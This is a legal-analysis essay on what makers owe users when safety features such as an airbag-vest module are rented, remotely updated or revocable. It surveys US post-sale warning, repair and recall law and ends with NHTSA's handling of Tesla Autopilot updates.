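# Safety obligations when AI capabilities are rented, updated and revocable

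## What changes when a safety feature is rented instead of sold?

Some products now protect people with software that the company can rewrite, charge for monthly or turn off after the customer has taken the product home. A safety feature is any function whose failure or absence raises someone's risk of injury. Automatic braking in a car clearly qualifies, but some other functions are disputed. The legal question is what the company owes to people who rely on the feature. Much of the relevant law developed around goods that the company no longer controlled once it had sold them. The same question arises for AI models that people use over the internet, which stay on the company's own computers.

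The Klim Ai-1, an airbag vest worn under a motorcycle jacket, shows most of the problem on a small scale. Klim, a maker of riding gear, sells the vest. In&motion, a French company, supplies the In&box, a module in the back of the vest that contains the sensors, battery and crash-detection algorithm. By In&motion's figures, the system detects a crash and inflates the airbag in under 60 milliseconds. The airbag is meant to protect the chest, abdomen, spine and neck. The vest has no cord to the bike that could trigger the airbag, so without a working module it serves only as a back pad.

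When Klim brought out the vest in 2021, riders paid Klim $399.99 for it and paid In&motion for the module, either $399 once or a rental of $12 a month or $120 a year, Cycle News (2021) reported. By January 2026 the vest had dropped to $299.99, but the module's terms had not changed, according to Klim's *Ai-1 Airbag Vest* page. Most riders seem to rent. Tucano Urbano, a clothing brand that uses the same module, says 95% of In&motion's customers do.

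If a renter stops paying, the protection ends in stages. In&motion warns the rider 30 days before a payment card expires. After a missed payment, the airbag works normally for another 30 days while notices go out. Then the module stops detecting crashes until the rider pays. In&motion promises that if the grace period ends during a ride, the airbag will keep working until the ride is over. The vest will not start up for the next ride, and lights on the module show that it is inactive. Klim published these details in an FAQ after bad press. webBikeWorld quoted the FAQ but still objected that a missed payment could leave the vest useless in an accident. Klim said "there isn't much we can do" about riders who ignore the lights.

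The module's lights are therefore an important warning. In the manual, In&motion explains that two lights flashing red mean the airbag will not work, and lists the subscription as the first thing to check. But the module sits at the rider's back, under a jacket, so the rider can notice a red light only while dressing. The module also wakes by itself when it senses motion, so a rider used to that has little reason to look at it before setting off. Emails and app notices partly make up for this, for riders who read them.

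### What the maker keeps

After a rider has the vest, In&motion still has information about its use, access to change it, and control over whether it works at all. *Proximity-Driven Liability*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2013), also uses the words information, access and control for what connected products give the companies that sell them.

The module records rides and crashes and sends the data to In&motion, whose engineers use it to refine the detection algorithm. In May 2021 Klim put the total at more than 20 million miles. By November 2024 In&motion was advertising more than 50 million miles, 40,000 riders and 2,000 "crash interventions". Klim describes the data as anonymous and lets riders opt out of collection. In&motion's manual uses the word "pseudonymized", which usually means that someone with the right key could still link a record to a person. This matters for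 safety as well as privacy, because a company that can trace a pattern of failures to particular riders can also tell them about it. Even without that link, In&motion has an account and an email address for each customer.

In&motion sends software updates to the module through the rider's Wi-Fi or phone, so no workshop visit is needed. Anything the company learns from one rider's crash can change how every other rider's vest behaves.

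Buying the module gives a rider less control over whether it keeps working than the price list suggests. A rider who pays $399 to own it must still connect it to In&motion at least once a year, or it locks until the next connection. In&motion's *Terms of Use* (2020), the contract for American customers, gives both buyers and renters a licence to use the service that In&motion may end "at any time for any reason or no reason". The company was still hosting that text in July 2025.

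The company that makes an ordinary helmet rarely knows who bought it and learns nothing about how the buyer wears it. The company cannot fix a weak strap without getting the helmet back, and it cannot make the helmet stop protecting someone. Smith noted that lawyers generally assume a seller's control of a product ends when the seller sells it, and this is true of the helmet.

The maker's powers therefore come from the network connection, and renting adds two things. The first is legal ownership. Under In&motion's *General Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), its French-law contract for renters, the module remains the company's property and the customer must return it when the lease ends. The second is a regular occasion to use that control, because a bill falls due every month or year. Companies have also used such control over goods they had sold. Smith gives the example of Amazon, which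 in 2009 deleted unauthorised editions of some books, including George Orwell's *1984*, from customers' Kindle e-readers. The law professor Rebecca Crootof uses the term "remote interference" for a company's use of a network connection to alter or deactivate a customer's device.

### Update, lapse and withdrawal

In its American contract, In&motion reserves the right to change the service, or to stop providing it or any of its features "to you or to Users generally", without prior notice. This covers three different events, which are useful to distinguish.

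An update changes how the feature behaves while the customer still has it. In&motion's *In&box updates* page lists updates to its airbag module from 2018 to May 2024. One in May 2020 improved the detection of falls after a loss of control at 25 km/h and above, and cut average detection time by 15%. The company reported that the module detected 91% of all types of fall on the street in June 2021 and 95% in May 2022. If those figures are right, the May 2022 update cut missed falls from nine in a hundred to five, and riders whose modules had not yet received it had a measurably worse airbag. An update can also make the airbag worse, through a bug or a change that improves protection for most riders but reduces it for a few.

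A lapse takes the feature from one customer because payments stopped or a trial period ended. The missed bill on the Ai-1 is the clearest example. Renters on a monthly plan can also choose to pause for up to four months a year, for example over the winter, and the module stays inactive until they reactivate it. For riders who don't choose a lapse, the promised warning differs between documents. According to the FAQ, they get 30 days of normal working. The French-law lease gives the customer a month from the first email, then requires a second email before In&motion deactivates anything. The American terms allow In&motion to cancel a subscription for non-payment at any time and without prior notice. The company may well follow the FAQ everywhere in practice, but if it cut off an American rider early, the contract would favour In&motion.

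In a withdrawal, the maker ends the feature for a whole group of users, including those who have paid every bill. In&motion has reserved the right to do this, though RevZilla's *Klim Ai-1 Airbag Vest* listing still had the vest in stock in December 2025. A withdrawal can also be unintended. CARA's *IN&MOTION* profile describes a company of 80 people and gives a forecast of more than 100,000 motorcyclists using its airbags by 2025. If the company closed and its servers shut down, the yearly check would lock even the modules that riders had bought outright, unless someone first released an update removing the check.

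A lapse, a withdrawal and a bad update differ in who can prevent the harm. A rider can prevent a lapse by paying. If the feature is withdrawn, the rider can only buy another vest, and needs enough notice to do so. After a bad update, the rider may have no way of knowing that anything has changed. A feature is revocable if the maker alone can end it by lapse or withdrawal.

### The case for renting

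Klim and In&motion defend the subscription mainly on price, since airbag vests are expensive and renting lowers the cost of getting started. In 2021 a buyer needed about $800 to ride with a working vest, while a renter on the annual plan needed about $520. A reviewer at Rider Magazine credited the subscription with making the vest itself cheaper than its competitors. The long-run cost depends on whether the renter later buys the module. By late 2024 In&motion was letting renters unlock it permanently for $99 after three years. Those who did paid $459 in total for a module that costs $399 outright, but had an unlimited warranty while renting instead of the buyer's two years. A renter who never bought the module would pay $1,200 over ten years, though the plan also includes a new module every three years. According to In&motion's *How to buy the In&box if I have a Revolution formula?* page,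 renters can now buy the module at any time, at a price that falls every six months.

These are decent terms, and the lower price is a serious safety argument for renting, because a vest that sometimes lapses may prevent more injuries than one the rider never bought. Whether it does depends on how many more people buy at the lower price and how many later ride with a deactivated module, and Klim's FAQ gives neither number. Cheaper rivals also weaken the argument. Steffen (2026) reported in *Airbagweste fürs Volk* that Dainese's Smart GO vest costs 349 euros. If that price covers a complete system with no later fees, renting is no longer the obvious way to make airbags affordable.

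The best evidence of improvement is the rise from 91% to 95%, although the figures are the company's own. There is less evidence of improvement after that. Between May 2022 and May 2024 the release notes list no new detection algorithm, only work on Wi-Fi, battery life, standby, inflator detection and bugs, with one entry about saving space "for future algorithms". Some of this work matters to safety, since a module that fails to sync will lock, but it is not the continually evolving protection described in the advertisements.

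The funding argument seems stronger. A company that earns money only from new sales has less reason to pay engineers to keep old modules working. Renters keep paying, and in return the French-law lease commits In&motion to regular corrective updates and free replacement of faulty modules throughout the subscription. But buyers also get software updates at no further charge, and if 95% of customers rent, renters' fees probably pay for much of the support that owners receive. Renters therefore get more commitments from the maker than buyers do, though the maker also has more ways to end them.

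### Duty, fault and defect

In&motion's American contract limits its liability in contract, tort, negligence and strict liability, which cover most of the legal grounds for a claim. How far a company can limit its liability in this way is a separate dispute.

Contract duties come from promises. A rider who pays for 30 days of grace and gets ten can complain that In&motion broke its word, and the two sides can mostly write their bargain as they like. Tort law covers wrongs outside any bargain, so its duties apply whether or not anyone promised anything, and they protect strangers. As Smith pointed out, the person who sues over a dangerous product need not have bought it or even used it. Automatic braking illustrates this better than the vest, whose wearer is nearly always the one who gets hurt. A driver who lets the subscription lapse may hit a pedestrian who never agreed to any contract.

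Negligence is the most common tort. The injured person must show that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and so caused the injury. Many disputes over revocable features will center on duty. American courts readily find a duty where someone's conduct creates a danger, but are much more reluctant to require someone who did not create a danger to rescue others from it. A company that switches off a safety feature can reasonably argue that it merely stopped helping, and that the danger was always the motorcycle. The rider can reasonably reply that the company sold protection, encouraged people to depend on it and then took it away, which looks more like creating a danger.

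Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes even if the company took every precaution. American courts generally apply the same rule to businesses that lease products. The law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the company's own plan, such as an In&box with a cracked solder joint. A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, as when every module works as intended but the algorithm misses a kind of fall that a reasonable alternative would have caught. A warning defect is a failure to warn users clearly about a risk. For design and warning defects, courts mostly ask whether the design or the warning was reasonable, which is close to a negligence test. It is unclear whether strict liability covers software, because the rule applies to products and Smith in 2013 called software only "arguably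 a product".

Courts usually judge a defect by the state of the product when it left the seller. That works for a helmet, but an In&box might receive a dozen versions of its software after that date. Smith argues that the powers a maker keeps could enlarge its duties both at the sale and afterwards. A lapsed subscription is the hardest case to fit into the three categories of defect (manufacturing, design and warning). If a vest stays flat in a crash because a payment card expired two months earlier, nothing has broken, the module stopped as designed, and the red lights came on as planned. The rider's lawyer would have to argue that a safety device built to stop protecting people over an unpaid $12 is badly designed, or that lights on the rider's own back are a poor warning. Otherwise, the lawyer would have to argue, without claiming a defect, that In&motion had a duty to do more than send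 an email because it knew who the rider was and that the vest was inactive.

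## When must a maker warn or repair after the sale?

A rider who sued In&motion over a lapsed vest would rely partly on what the company learned after supplying it. American courts have accepted some such claims for decades. Judges in Michigan and Kansas treat *Comstock v. General Motors Corp* (1959), a Michigan Supreme Court decision about the brakes on a 1953 Buick, as the founding case.

Within weeks of the 1953 Buick's launch, a Michigan dealership began to see the car's power brakes fail without warning. A sealing ring in the brake cylinder hardened with age and cold, the fluid escaped, and the pedal went to the floor without slowing the car. Buick, a division of General Motors, sent dealers a bulletin in November 1953 and produced about 52,000 repair kits in two quarters. Dealers fitted the kits at GM's expense whenever a 1953 Buick came into the shop, but nobody told the owners. Clifford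 Wentworth, the dealership's assistant service manager, testified that Buick had barred him from writing to them: "It was a hush thing." Buick's general service manager said that contacting owners was the dealers' job, and that the company didn't know who all the owners were.

One of those owners was Leon Friend, whose brakes failed in January 1954. He drove to the dealership behind his wife, so that he could use her car as a bumper. Wentworth wrote up the job, forgot about the brakes a few minutes later, and drove the Buick into a mechanic, Robert Comstock, who lost his right leg.

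The trial judge ended the case against GM because Wentworth's carelessness had broken the causal link between the company's conduct and the injury. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed. It accepted that a jury might find GM's design and testing reasonable, but held that once GM discovered it had built thousands of brakes with a bad part, it had to "take all reasonable means to convey effective warning" to the buyers. GM replied that a warning would have changed nothing, because Friend already knew that his brakes had failed. The court answered that a prompt warning would in all likelihood have led him to have the brakes repaired before they failed.

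So a free repair is no substitute for a warning. GM's repair reached only owners who happened to visit a dealer. In&motion's updates have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since they reach a module only when the rider connects it.

### Section 10

In 1998 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, included a general version of this duty in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A Restatement sets out the law that American judges have built up case by case, in numbered rules with comments. It has no legal force until a state's courts or legislature adopt it, but many do. Peck recounts in *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution* (2022) how courts across the country quickly adopted the strict-liability rule in the Institute's previous Restatement of torts.

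Section 10 applies to anyone in the business of selling "or otherwise distributing" products. Such a business is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. A reasonable person would do so if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The product "poses a substantial risk of harm" to people or property, and the seller knows this or "reasonably should know" it.
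2. The seller can identify the people it might warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The Institute's comments tell judges to check that there is proof of all four before letting a jury decide.

*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, is a good example of the test and also involved a rented product. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured when he fell from the back of a golf car during a race weekend in 2006. Textron had made the car and sold it to a dealer, which leased it to the speedway. The only warning about riding on the back was on the dashboard, where someone on the back would not see it. In 2003 a lawyer had written to Textron on behalf of a family whose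 relative had died falling off another of its cars, asking for a warning on the rear. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently told nobody else in the company. Textron also knew which dealer owned the car, because the dealer used to write in for new decals.

Textron argued that Jenks and the speedway's staff already understood the danger. The judge replied that the test depends on what a reasonable seller would assume about users, regardless of what the victim knew, and he allowed the claim to go to trial. He was a federal judge applying state law, and New Hampshire's highest court had not ruled on the point, so he was predicting what it would decide.

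### The states disagree

By 2014 a majority of states required some form of post-sale warning, according to Lens's *Warning* (2014). Illinois is the best-known exception. In *Jablonski v. Ford Motor Co* (2011), a driver had hit the back of the Jablonski family's Lincoln Town Car, and a pipe wrench in the trunk punctured the fuel tank. The car caught fire and Mr Jablonski died. A jury awarded $43 million against Ford, but the Illinois Supreme Court reversed the award. A law blog's report, *Illinois Supreme Court declines to adopt post-sale duty to warn* (2011), explained that the judges had considered section 10 and rejected it. According to the National Law Review, an Illinois maker therefore has no duty to warn of defects it first discovers after the sale, or to retrofit its products to fix them. Bexis, who blogs about drug and device law from the defence side, lists federal rulings that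 reach the same result for Mississippi and Oklahoma.

The Kansas Supreme Court took a middle course in *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich Mfg. Co.* (1993). In 1977 Ryan Patton's father bought a farm cultivator with two hinged wings that folded upright. In 1990 Patton stood under a raised wing and pulled out its locking pin, and the wing fell on him. For its ruling, the court assumed that Patton's account of the facts was true. On that account, the maker, Hutchinson Wil-Rich, had known about similar accidents since 1983. Its competitor Deere had begun a mandatory safety programme for its own cultivators that year, and a Hutchinson Wil-Rich vice-president had decided that leaving his company's machines unchanged was an acceptable risk.

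The court held that Kansas makers may have to warn in such a case, but have no duty to retrofit or recall. The duty to warn applies only if the hazard is life-threatening, the defect dates from manufacture, the maker could not have foreseen it at the time of sale, and the maker can readily trace the buyers. Even then, the maker need only act reasonably. The court listed eight factors for judging that, including the severity and likelihood of the harm, the number of units sold and the cost of finding users. In discussing cost, it asked whether the maker had "an ongoing relationship with the purchaser" that gave it a practical way to warn, as a company that bills its customers every month does.

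New Jersey goes further than Kansas. Its product liability statute covers dangers that a maker discovers, or reasonably should discover, after the product has left its control. *After The Sale* (2016), a guide to the statute by the law firm Riker Danzig, describes *Dixon v. Jacobsen*, a case about a snow thrower made in 1965. The plaintiff's father bought it at a garage sale in 1986 and wrote to the maker asking for "any information" about it. The maker sent him the 1965 manuals but did not tell him that later models had a control that stopped the machine when the user stepped away, or that later warnings described the blades in the discharge chute more explicitly. His 16-year-old son lost fingers to those blades. An appeals court noted that other states had rejected the duty to warn because finding owners is a burden, but said that "no such policy consideration exists where the owner is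 known". In&motion can likewise identify its customers, because each has an account.

Suppose a rider crashed in June 2022 and had not installed the previous month's In&motion update. By the company's own figures, an updated module would have caught more falls. Whether the rider could claim for a missing post-sale warning would depend on the state. In Illinois the rider would have no such claim. In Kansas the claim would probably fail too, because the court declined to make manufacturers tell past customers about improvements, and an older algorithm does not become defective when a better one appears. In New Jersey the rider could cite *Dixon* and argue that In&motion knew the owner, knew about the safer version and could easily have said why the update mattered. If In&motion had sent a clear notice, the rider would probably lose there as well.

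The Kansas rule also requires that the defect date from manufacture, a gap that matters more for software than for cultivators. If a product is sound when sold and an update in its third year introduces a bug, that defect does not meet the requirement. Michigan's court has likewise held that a maker has no continuing duty to warn if there was no problem at manufacture. Section 10 avoids the difficulty because its drafters meant it to apply whether or not the product was defective at the original sale. Kansas judges wrote their rule for machines that the maker does not alter after sale, but they might well extend it to a danger that the maker itself sent into the customer's home.

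### What a continuing connection changes

Smith argues that each limit in section 10 weakens when the maker stays connected to the product. The Restatement's comments describe post-sale warnings as "invariably costly" and potentially crushing if every new risk required one. Smith replies that the drafters were thinking of a time when makers searched old sales records to find their customers.

The first limit is what the maker knows or reasonably should know. The drafters thought that constantly monitoring products in the field was "usually too burdensome" to expect, but companies that sell connected products now do it for their own purposes. Smith adds that companies will receive customers' complaints through social media without asking for them, and may soon find it hard to remain unaware of a problem. This makes the "reasonably should know" standard much more demanding, because a company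 that records every crash will struggle to argue that it could not have noticed a pattern in its own data.

A company can also be expected to know what its rivals know. Boedecker, Morgan and Saviers (1998), in *Continuing Duty to Warn*, give the example of two makers of vending machines that dispense a free can when tilted. The first maker learns that machines have toppled onto people and writes to the bottling company that owns them, offering warning labels and kits to anchor the machines to the wall. The second maker uses the same design but warns nobody, and one of its machines then kills a teenager. Boedecker and colleagues see no reason why the second maker could not have discovered what the first did, and conclude that it should have known of the danger by then.

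Leases, service contracts and licence agreements weaken the limit on identification because they give a company a current list of users, including people who were not the original buyers. The product itself can often deliver the warning, which weakens the limit on communication. Both changes lower the cost of warning, which the last condition weighs against the risk. Smith concedes that reaching everyone may still be expensive, but thinks warning most of them may not be.

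That leaves what Smith calls a "last-mile problem". If a company warns 98% of its users and someone in the other 2% gets hurt, a court has to decide whether the company owed that person anything more. A judge usually decides whether a duty exists, and a jury decides whether the company met it. Smith expects states to split. Some would let a jury consider whether the company did enough to reach that user, and in others a judge might rule that it owed that user no duty.

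Smith's argument is persuasive on identifying users and on the cost of warning them, but a network connection does not help with some other parts of section 10. Users must still be unaware of the danger. A maker that has emailed a rider twice about an unpaid bill can reasonably assume that the rider knows about the lapse, though it has less reason to if nobody opened the emails. Users must also be able to act on the warning, and a rider who hears that the airbag may fail to detect certain falls can do little except stop relying on it.

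It is also unclear whether a safety device "poses" a risk when it merely fails to protect. In *Comstock* the Michigan Supreme Court called brakes one of the car's most crucial safety features and readily treated a car without them as dangerous. But GM had made the whole car, whereas In&motion did not make the motorcycle and can more easily argue that the risk came from something else. The better view is probably that a vest riders wrongly believe is working is dangerous in itself, because they may ride differently or leave other protection at home. No case discussed here settles the question.

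The post-sale duty to warn also fits a planned lapse poorly. Courts developed the duty for dangers that the maker did not know about at the time of sale, but In&motion knew from the start that the module would stop after a missed payment. It learns later which riders are now unprotected. *Dixon* and section 10 could allow a claim based on that knowledge, but the Kansas rule does not, because it requires a defect that the maker could not have foreseen.

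### Is a warning worth its cost?

In a hypothetical case, a connected service has 500,000 users, and its maker discovers a fault that gives each of them a 1 in 10 million chance of injury per year. The maker should expect one injury every 20 years. If each injury costs $1 million, the expected harm is $50,000 a year, or ten cents per user.

Mailing every user a letter at $2 each would cost $1 million. Even if the letters prevented every injury, they would take 20 years to pay for themselves, so they are hard to justify. Notices in the app at one cent each would cost $5,000 and would pay for themselves within a year if they prevented one injury in ten. The letters would break even in the first year only if the risk were 20 times higher, at 2 in a million. Letters and notices address the same danger from the same product, and only the cost of reaching people differs, which is the core of Smith's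 point.

Courts decide these cases by a standard of reasonableness, not by this arithmetic. In Kansas the economic burden is only one of eight factors, and the judges refused to set a "bright line" rule for every kind of product. A jury will also see an injured person whom the company could have warned for a cent. Companies that make such calculations should expect a plaintiff's lawyer to present them to the jury. The Kansas Supreme Court's account of the facts included the vice-president's view that Hutchinson Wil-Rich was running an acceptable risk.

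The example also leaves out the cost of investigating the fault and working out what to tell people, which is the same whether the warning goes by post or by app. More importantly, each warning uses up some of users' attention. Boedecker and colleagues observe that companies which cannot tell when the law requires a warning tend to warn too much, which overloads people with information. At a cent a notice, a cautious legal department could send one for every 1-in-10-million risk it finds. Users would soon swipe them all away, including the one telling them that their airbag was off. This seems to be the strongest objection to Smith's argument. Lower sending costs make the problem worse, and the most sensible response is to count lost attention as part of the burden weighed under section 10.

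The duty could also lead companies to look for problems less and collect less data, because a maker is safer in court if it never learned of a danger. The "should know" standard partly removes this incentive. Smith also points out that criminal law and patent law treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as a form of knowledge, and suggests that some tort claims could do the same. But Smith accepts that a company may have good reasons, such as privacy, for not collecting some data. The incentive is probably weak for In&motion, because its engineers need the crash data to improve the algorithm. It would be stronger for a company whose data is useful only for finding its own faults.

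A related complaint is that juries judge companies by what came to light later. Victor Schwartz, a lawyer who helped shape the Restatement, called this "hindsight jurisprudence". Boedecker and colleagues answer that every judgment about what a company should have known is made after the event, and that judging companies only by what they did know would reward them for testing badly.

Lens objects that a duty depending on reasonableness will mostly fall on small manufacturers. Warning a few thousand customers costs a small firm little, so a court will think it should have done so, while a large firm can escape the duty by pointing to an enormous bill. A strict cost-benefit test should not produce this result, because the expected harm grows along with the bill. If the invented service had only 5,000 users, letters would cost $10,000 and the expected harm would be $500 a year, which is the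 same ratio of 20 to 1. But juries may well react to the total, and the Kansas factors encourage this by listing both the number of units sold and the economic burden on the maker. Lens concludes that courts should not adopt the duty in this form. The problem is smaller for connected products, since half a million notices in an app cost far less than half a million letters.

### Repairing and updating

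American courts have mostly refused to impose a duty to update, meaning a legal duty to correct a product already in use rather than just warn users about its dangers. Section 11 of the 1998 Restatement applies only when a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires a recall, or when the seller undertakes one voluntarily. In either case, the seller is liable if it fails to act reasonably in carrying out the recall. The drafters reasoned that makers constantly improve their products, and that a duty to recall the old version after every improvement would expose them to "incalculable costs".

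Bexis has collected decisions from more than thirty states in which courts refused to impose a duty to recall or repair products after sale, and courts are still refusing. In 2024 federal courts rejected such claims over a medical device in Alabama and an over-the-counter drug in Pennsylvania. In December 2025 a federal court in Alaska agreed with the carmaker Subaru that it had no affirmative duty to recall. The older cases involve forklifts, tyres, firearms, a toaster and a baby swing. A maker could fix these only by getting them back or sending someone out, so the judges' worries about cost make sense for those products.

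Of the cases in which courts refused to impose a duty to repair, the most useful here is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* (1995). In 1986 Michael Gregory crushed his thumb in a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal, and surgeons later amputated it. Cincinnati Incorporated had built the machine in 1964. Gregory argued that the company should have fitted safety guards to it in the years since, and a jury found in his favour, leaving him with $1 million after a reduction for his own carelessness.

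The Michigan court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that if the design was unreasonable in 1964, Gregory could recover for that, and a separate duty to repair would only add confusion. Evidence about safety devices developed after 1964 might lead the jury to condemn the original design unfairly. The court also reasoned that a duty to bring old machines up to current standards would discourage companies from inventing better machines. It left decisions about repair campaigns to legislatures and agencies, and refused to impose a duty to repair "absent some assumption of a duty or some controlling relationship".

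Those last words leave the possibility open but do not commit the court to it. The judges wrote that the facts would not fit the theory "even if we recognized" it. In more than twenty years, Cincinnati had answered two service calls, sent a price quotation on request and posted about thirty mailings. That was ordinary customer contact, and the company never regained control of the machine. By the same reasoning, a newsletter and a support line would not create a controlling relationship for an app company. The ability to rewrite a product's software or lock the product remotely looks much more like one. A separate opinion in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* agreed that this claim should fail, but said that reasonable care may sometimes require more than notifying buyers. It quoted a treatise under which a maker might have to supply a corrective device.

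The few cases that did impose such a duty come mostly from aviation. In *Noel v. United Aircraft* (1964), as the Michigan Supreme Court described it, a maker had agreed to examine an aircraft "as it now stands" for the possibility of a catastrophe, and the court held that the maker had taken on a continuing obligation by doing so. *Bell Helicopter v. Bradshaw* (1979) concerned a helicopter built in 1961 with tail rotor blades that were then state of the art. Bell introduced a safer design in 1968, but in 1975 one of the old blades failed and the helicopter crashed. The Texas court pointed out that Bell's authorised service station had control of the helicopter after the improved blades came out. Because Bell had taken on the job of replacing the old blades, it had to use the reasonable means available to it to finish.

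One explanation for these rulings is that air crashes are so deadly. Smith gives at least as much weight to the close relationship between aircraft makers and their customers, whom the makers routinely continue to advise on maintenance, operation and overhaul. If Smith is right, the cases should apply to other products whose makers keep a similar role, whereas the danger explanation would extend them to few consumer products. The Michigan judges seem to have relied on both explanations. They called the aviation cases extraordinary because of the danger, then checked whether Cincinnati's relationship with its customer resembled the ones in *Noel* and *Bradshaw*.

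### Two routes to a duty to update

Smith suggests two ways in which connected products could bring makers under a duty that courts have so far resisted.

One approach is to treat each renewal or update as a new sale. Smith's example is software for a home security system, which the maker updates automatically a year after the customer buys it. The year of purchase would still matter for faults in the hardware. But a court could ask what the maker knew and could have done at the time of the update for faults that the update introduced, and possibly for faults that it could have fixed and didn't. The injured person would then have an ordinary design defect claim and would not need to rely on a post-sale duty. This approach would also close the gap in the Kansas rule, because the defect would have existed at the latest "sale".

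The idea has some odd results. A monthly renter's product would be judged anew twelve times a year, while a buyer of the same module might have to rely on the date of the last update. If a customer's subscription lapsed in March, the product would be judged by March's standards, however dangerous it later turned out to be. The maker could also avoid restarting the clock by not updating. Whether software is a "product" at all is also unsettled, which matters most for AI models used over the internet.

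The other route relies on continuing control. Smith cites Douglas Richmond, who opposes a general duty to update but found that the few cases imposing one had three things in common: the danger was so extraordinary that a warning would not protect people, the maker could identify and locate owners, and the maker could regain control of the product. Connected products make the last two conditions easier to meet. Whether the first is met depends on whether users can protect themselves once they know of the danger. A rider who learns that an airbag module is faulty can leave the motorcycle at home, so a warning may be enough. Smith notes that a fully automated car may have no user in the ordinary sense to warn. The case for a duty to update is therefore strongest for features that act without asking anyone, and weaker for features that a person switches on and watches.

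Both routes face several objections. Developing and testing an update can be expensive even when sending it is nearly free, and a company that must keep fixing its products may prefer to sell ones it cannot update. Smith answers that leaving out the ability to update might itself become a design defect. The Kansas manufacturer warned that post-sale duties would lead firms to build less durable machines. Smith accepts that this incentive exists but doubts that it always does harm, because replacing an old machine with a safer one may prevent injuries. That argument is easier to make for cars than for a cultivator that a farm family expects to keep for decades.

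The most common objection is that courts are the wrong bodies to decide. The judges in Michigan and Kansas took this view, as does the Restatement. An agency can gather data on every unit in use and weigh the cost of a campaign against its benefits, while a jury sees one injured person. The Kansas judges listed federal recall statutes covering cars, consumer products, boats and medical devices, so courts would be filling a smaller gap than it might seem.

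Sending a fix over a network weakens the part of this objection that depends on the cost of locating and retrieving products, but not the rest. A change to a crash-detection algorithm may protect most riders better and a few riders worse. A jury hearing from one of those few would have little sense of how the change affected everyone else, and a court that ordered updates case by case could push a company into changes that injured more people than they saved. Regulators are better placed to make that judgment, provided that they have the authority and staff to do it. Where they don't, a court that refuses to impose a duty leaves the decision to the maker alone. Peck, who heads a law firm that litigates constitutional cases, expects judges to lose patience with this. He predicts that liability will come to depend on what a maker knew or should have known, what it should have done and when,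 because a connected product "never actually leaves its maker's remote but ever-present hands".

For now, a maker that has started to fix a problem faces a much greater risk of liability than one that never tried. Smith argues that an over-the-air update that works as a "virtual recall" should fall under section 11, which would require the maker to carry it out with reasonable care. The drafters covered voluntary recalls because they thought a company should not owe less for acting before a regulator forced it to. That reasoning fits an update sent to cure a known danger, though not every minor update. It would apply even in Illinois, where the highest court generally refuses to impose a post-sale duty but has recognised an exception for voluntary recalls. An Illinois company that sends a botched fix to half its users may therefore be liable, while one that discovers the same danger and does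 nothing may owe those users no post-sale duty.

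## When does a software update count as a recall?

Judges who refuse to impose a duty to update often say that the decision belongs to a regulator, which for cars in the United States is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA says that a carmaker that fixes a safety defect with an over-the-air update must also run a recall, even if no car goes back to a workshop. The best-documented disputes involve Tesla, which routinely updates its cars over the air, and are mostly about which updates fix a safety defect and whether the fix works.

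### The steps of a recall

NHTSA writes safety standards and can order or encourage a recall of products that violate them, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Motor Vehicle Safety*. The agency does not approve cars before makers build them.

NHTSA (2021) set out a maker's obligations in a letter to Tesla. Under 49 U.S.C. 30118, a section of the federal vehicle safety statute, a maker must notify NHTSA when it determines that its vehicles have a safety defect or fail to meet a federal safety standard. It must do so within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of the problem. Section 10 of the Restatement has a similar "should know" test. A defect counts only if it poses an unreasonable risk to safety. A car that fails to meet a standard generally needs a recall even if no one has had an accident.

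The maker then writes to the owners and repairs the cars free of charge. It also sends NHTSA quarterly reports of how many it has fixed. NHTSA told Congress that its staff oversee all stages and the completion rate, which is the share of recalled vehicles the maker has remedied.

The free-remedy rule covers repairing the defect. It does not clearly require the maker to keep providing the repaired feature for free, which matters more since Tesla moved Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature, to a subscription in 2026.

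Manufacturers file most recall paperwork themselves, but NHTSA can press for a recall. Its defects office starts with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which is required before NHTSA can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. After a recall, the office can open a "recall query" to examine whether the remedy was good enough.

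### How Autopilot came to have a recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front, and the driver has to supervise it constantly. In autumn 2021 regulators were investigating a spate of cases in which Teslas had steered into parked vehicles, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). In late September, during that investigation, Tesla sent some cars an update that helped Autopilot detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in poor light, but it did not file a recall.

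NHTSA wrote to Tesla on 12 October that any maker whose update "mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk" to safety must also file a recall notice. It asked what events had prompted Tesla's update, which cars had received it and why some could not. It also asked whether the update would have changed any of the crashes under investigation, and whether Tesla would file a recall or explain its refusal.

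Asking whether an update would have changed past crashes is a sensible way to tell a fix for a defect from an improvement, because if it would have, the old software was probably part of the cause. But almost any better driver-assistance software would have prevented some past crash, and the Kansas judges in *Patton* had good reason not to make manufacturers tell past customers about every improvement. NHTSA therefore still has to decide whether the old version was unreasonably dangerous.

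It spent two more years on that question. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, because the data were too thin, the other driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
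- In 145 the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111 the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident.

Investigators identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role. They concluded that Autopilot led drivers to trust it more than its weak checks on their attention justified.

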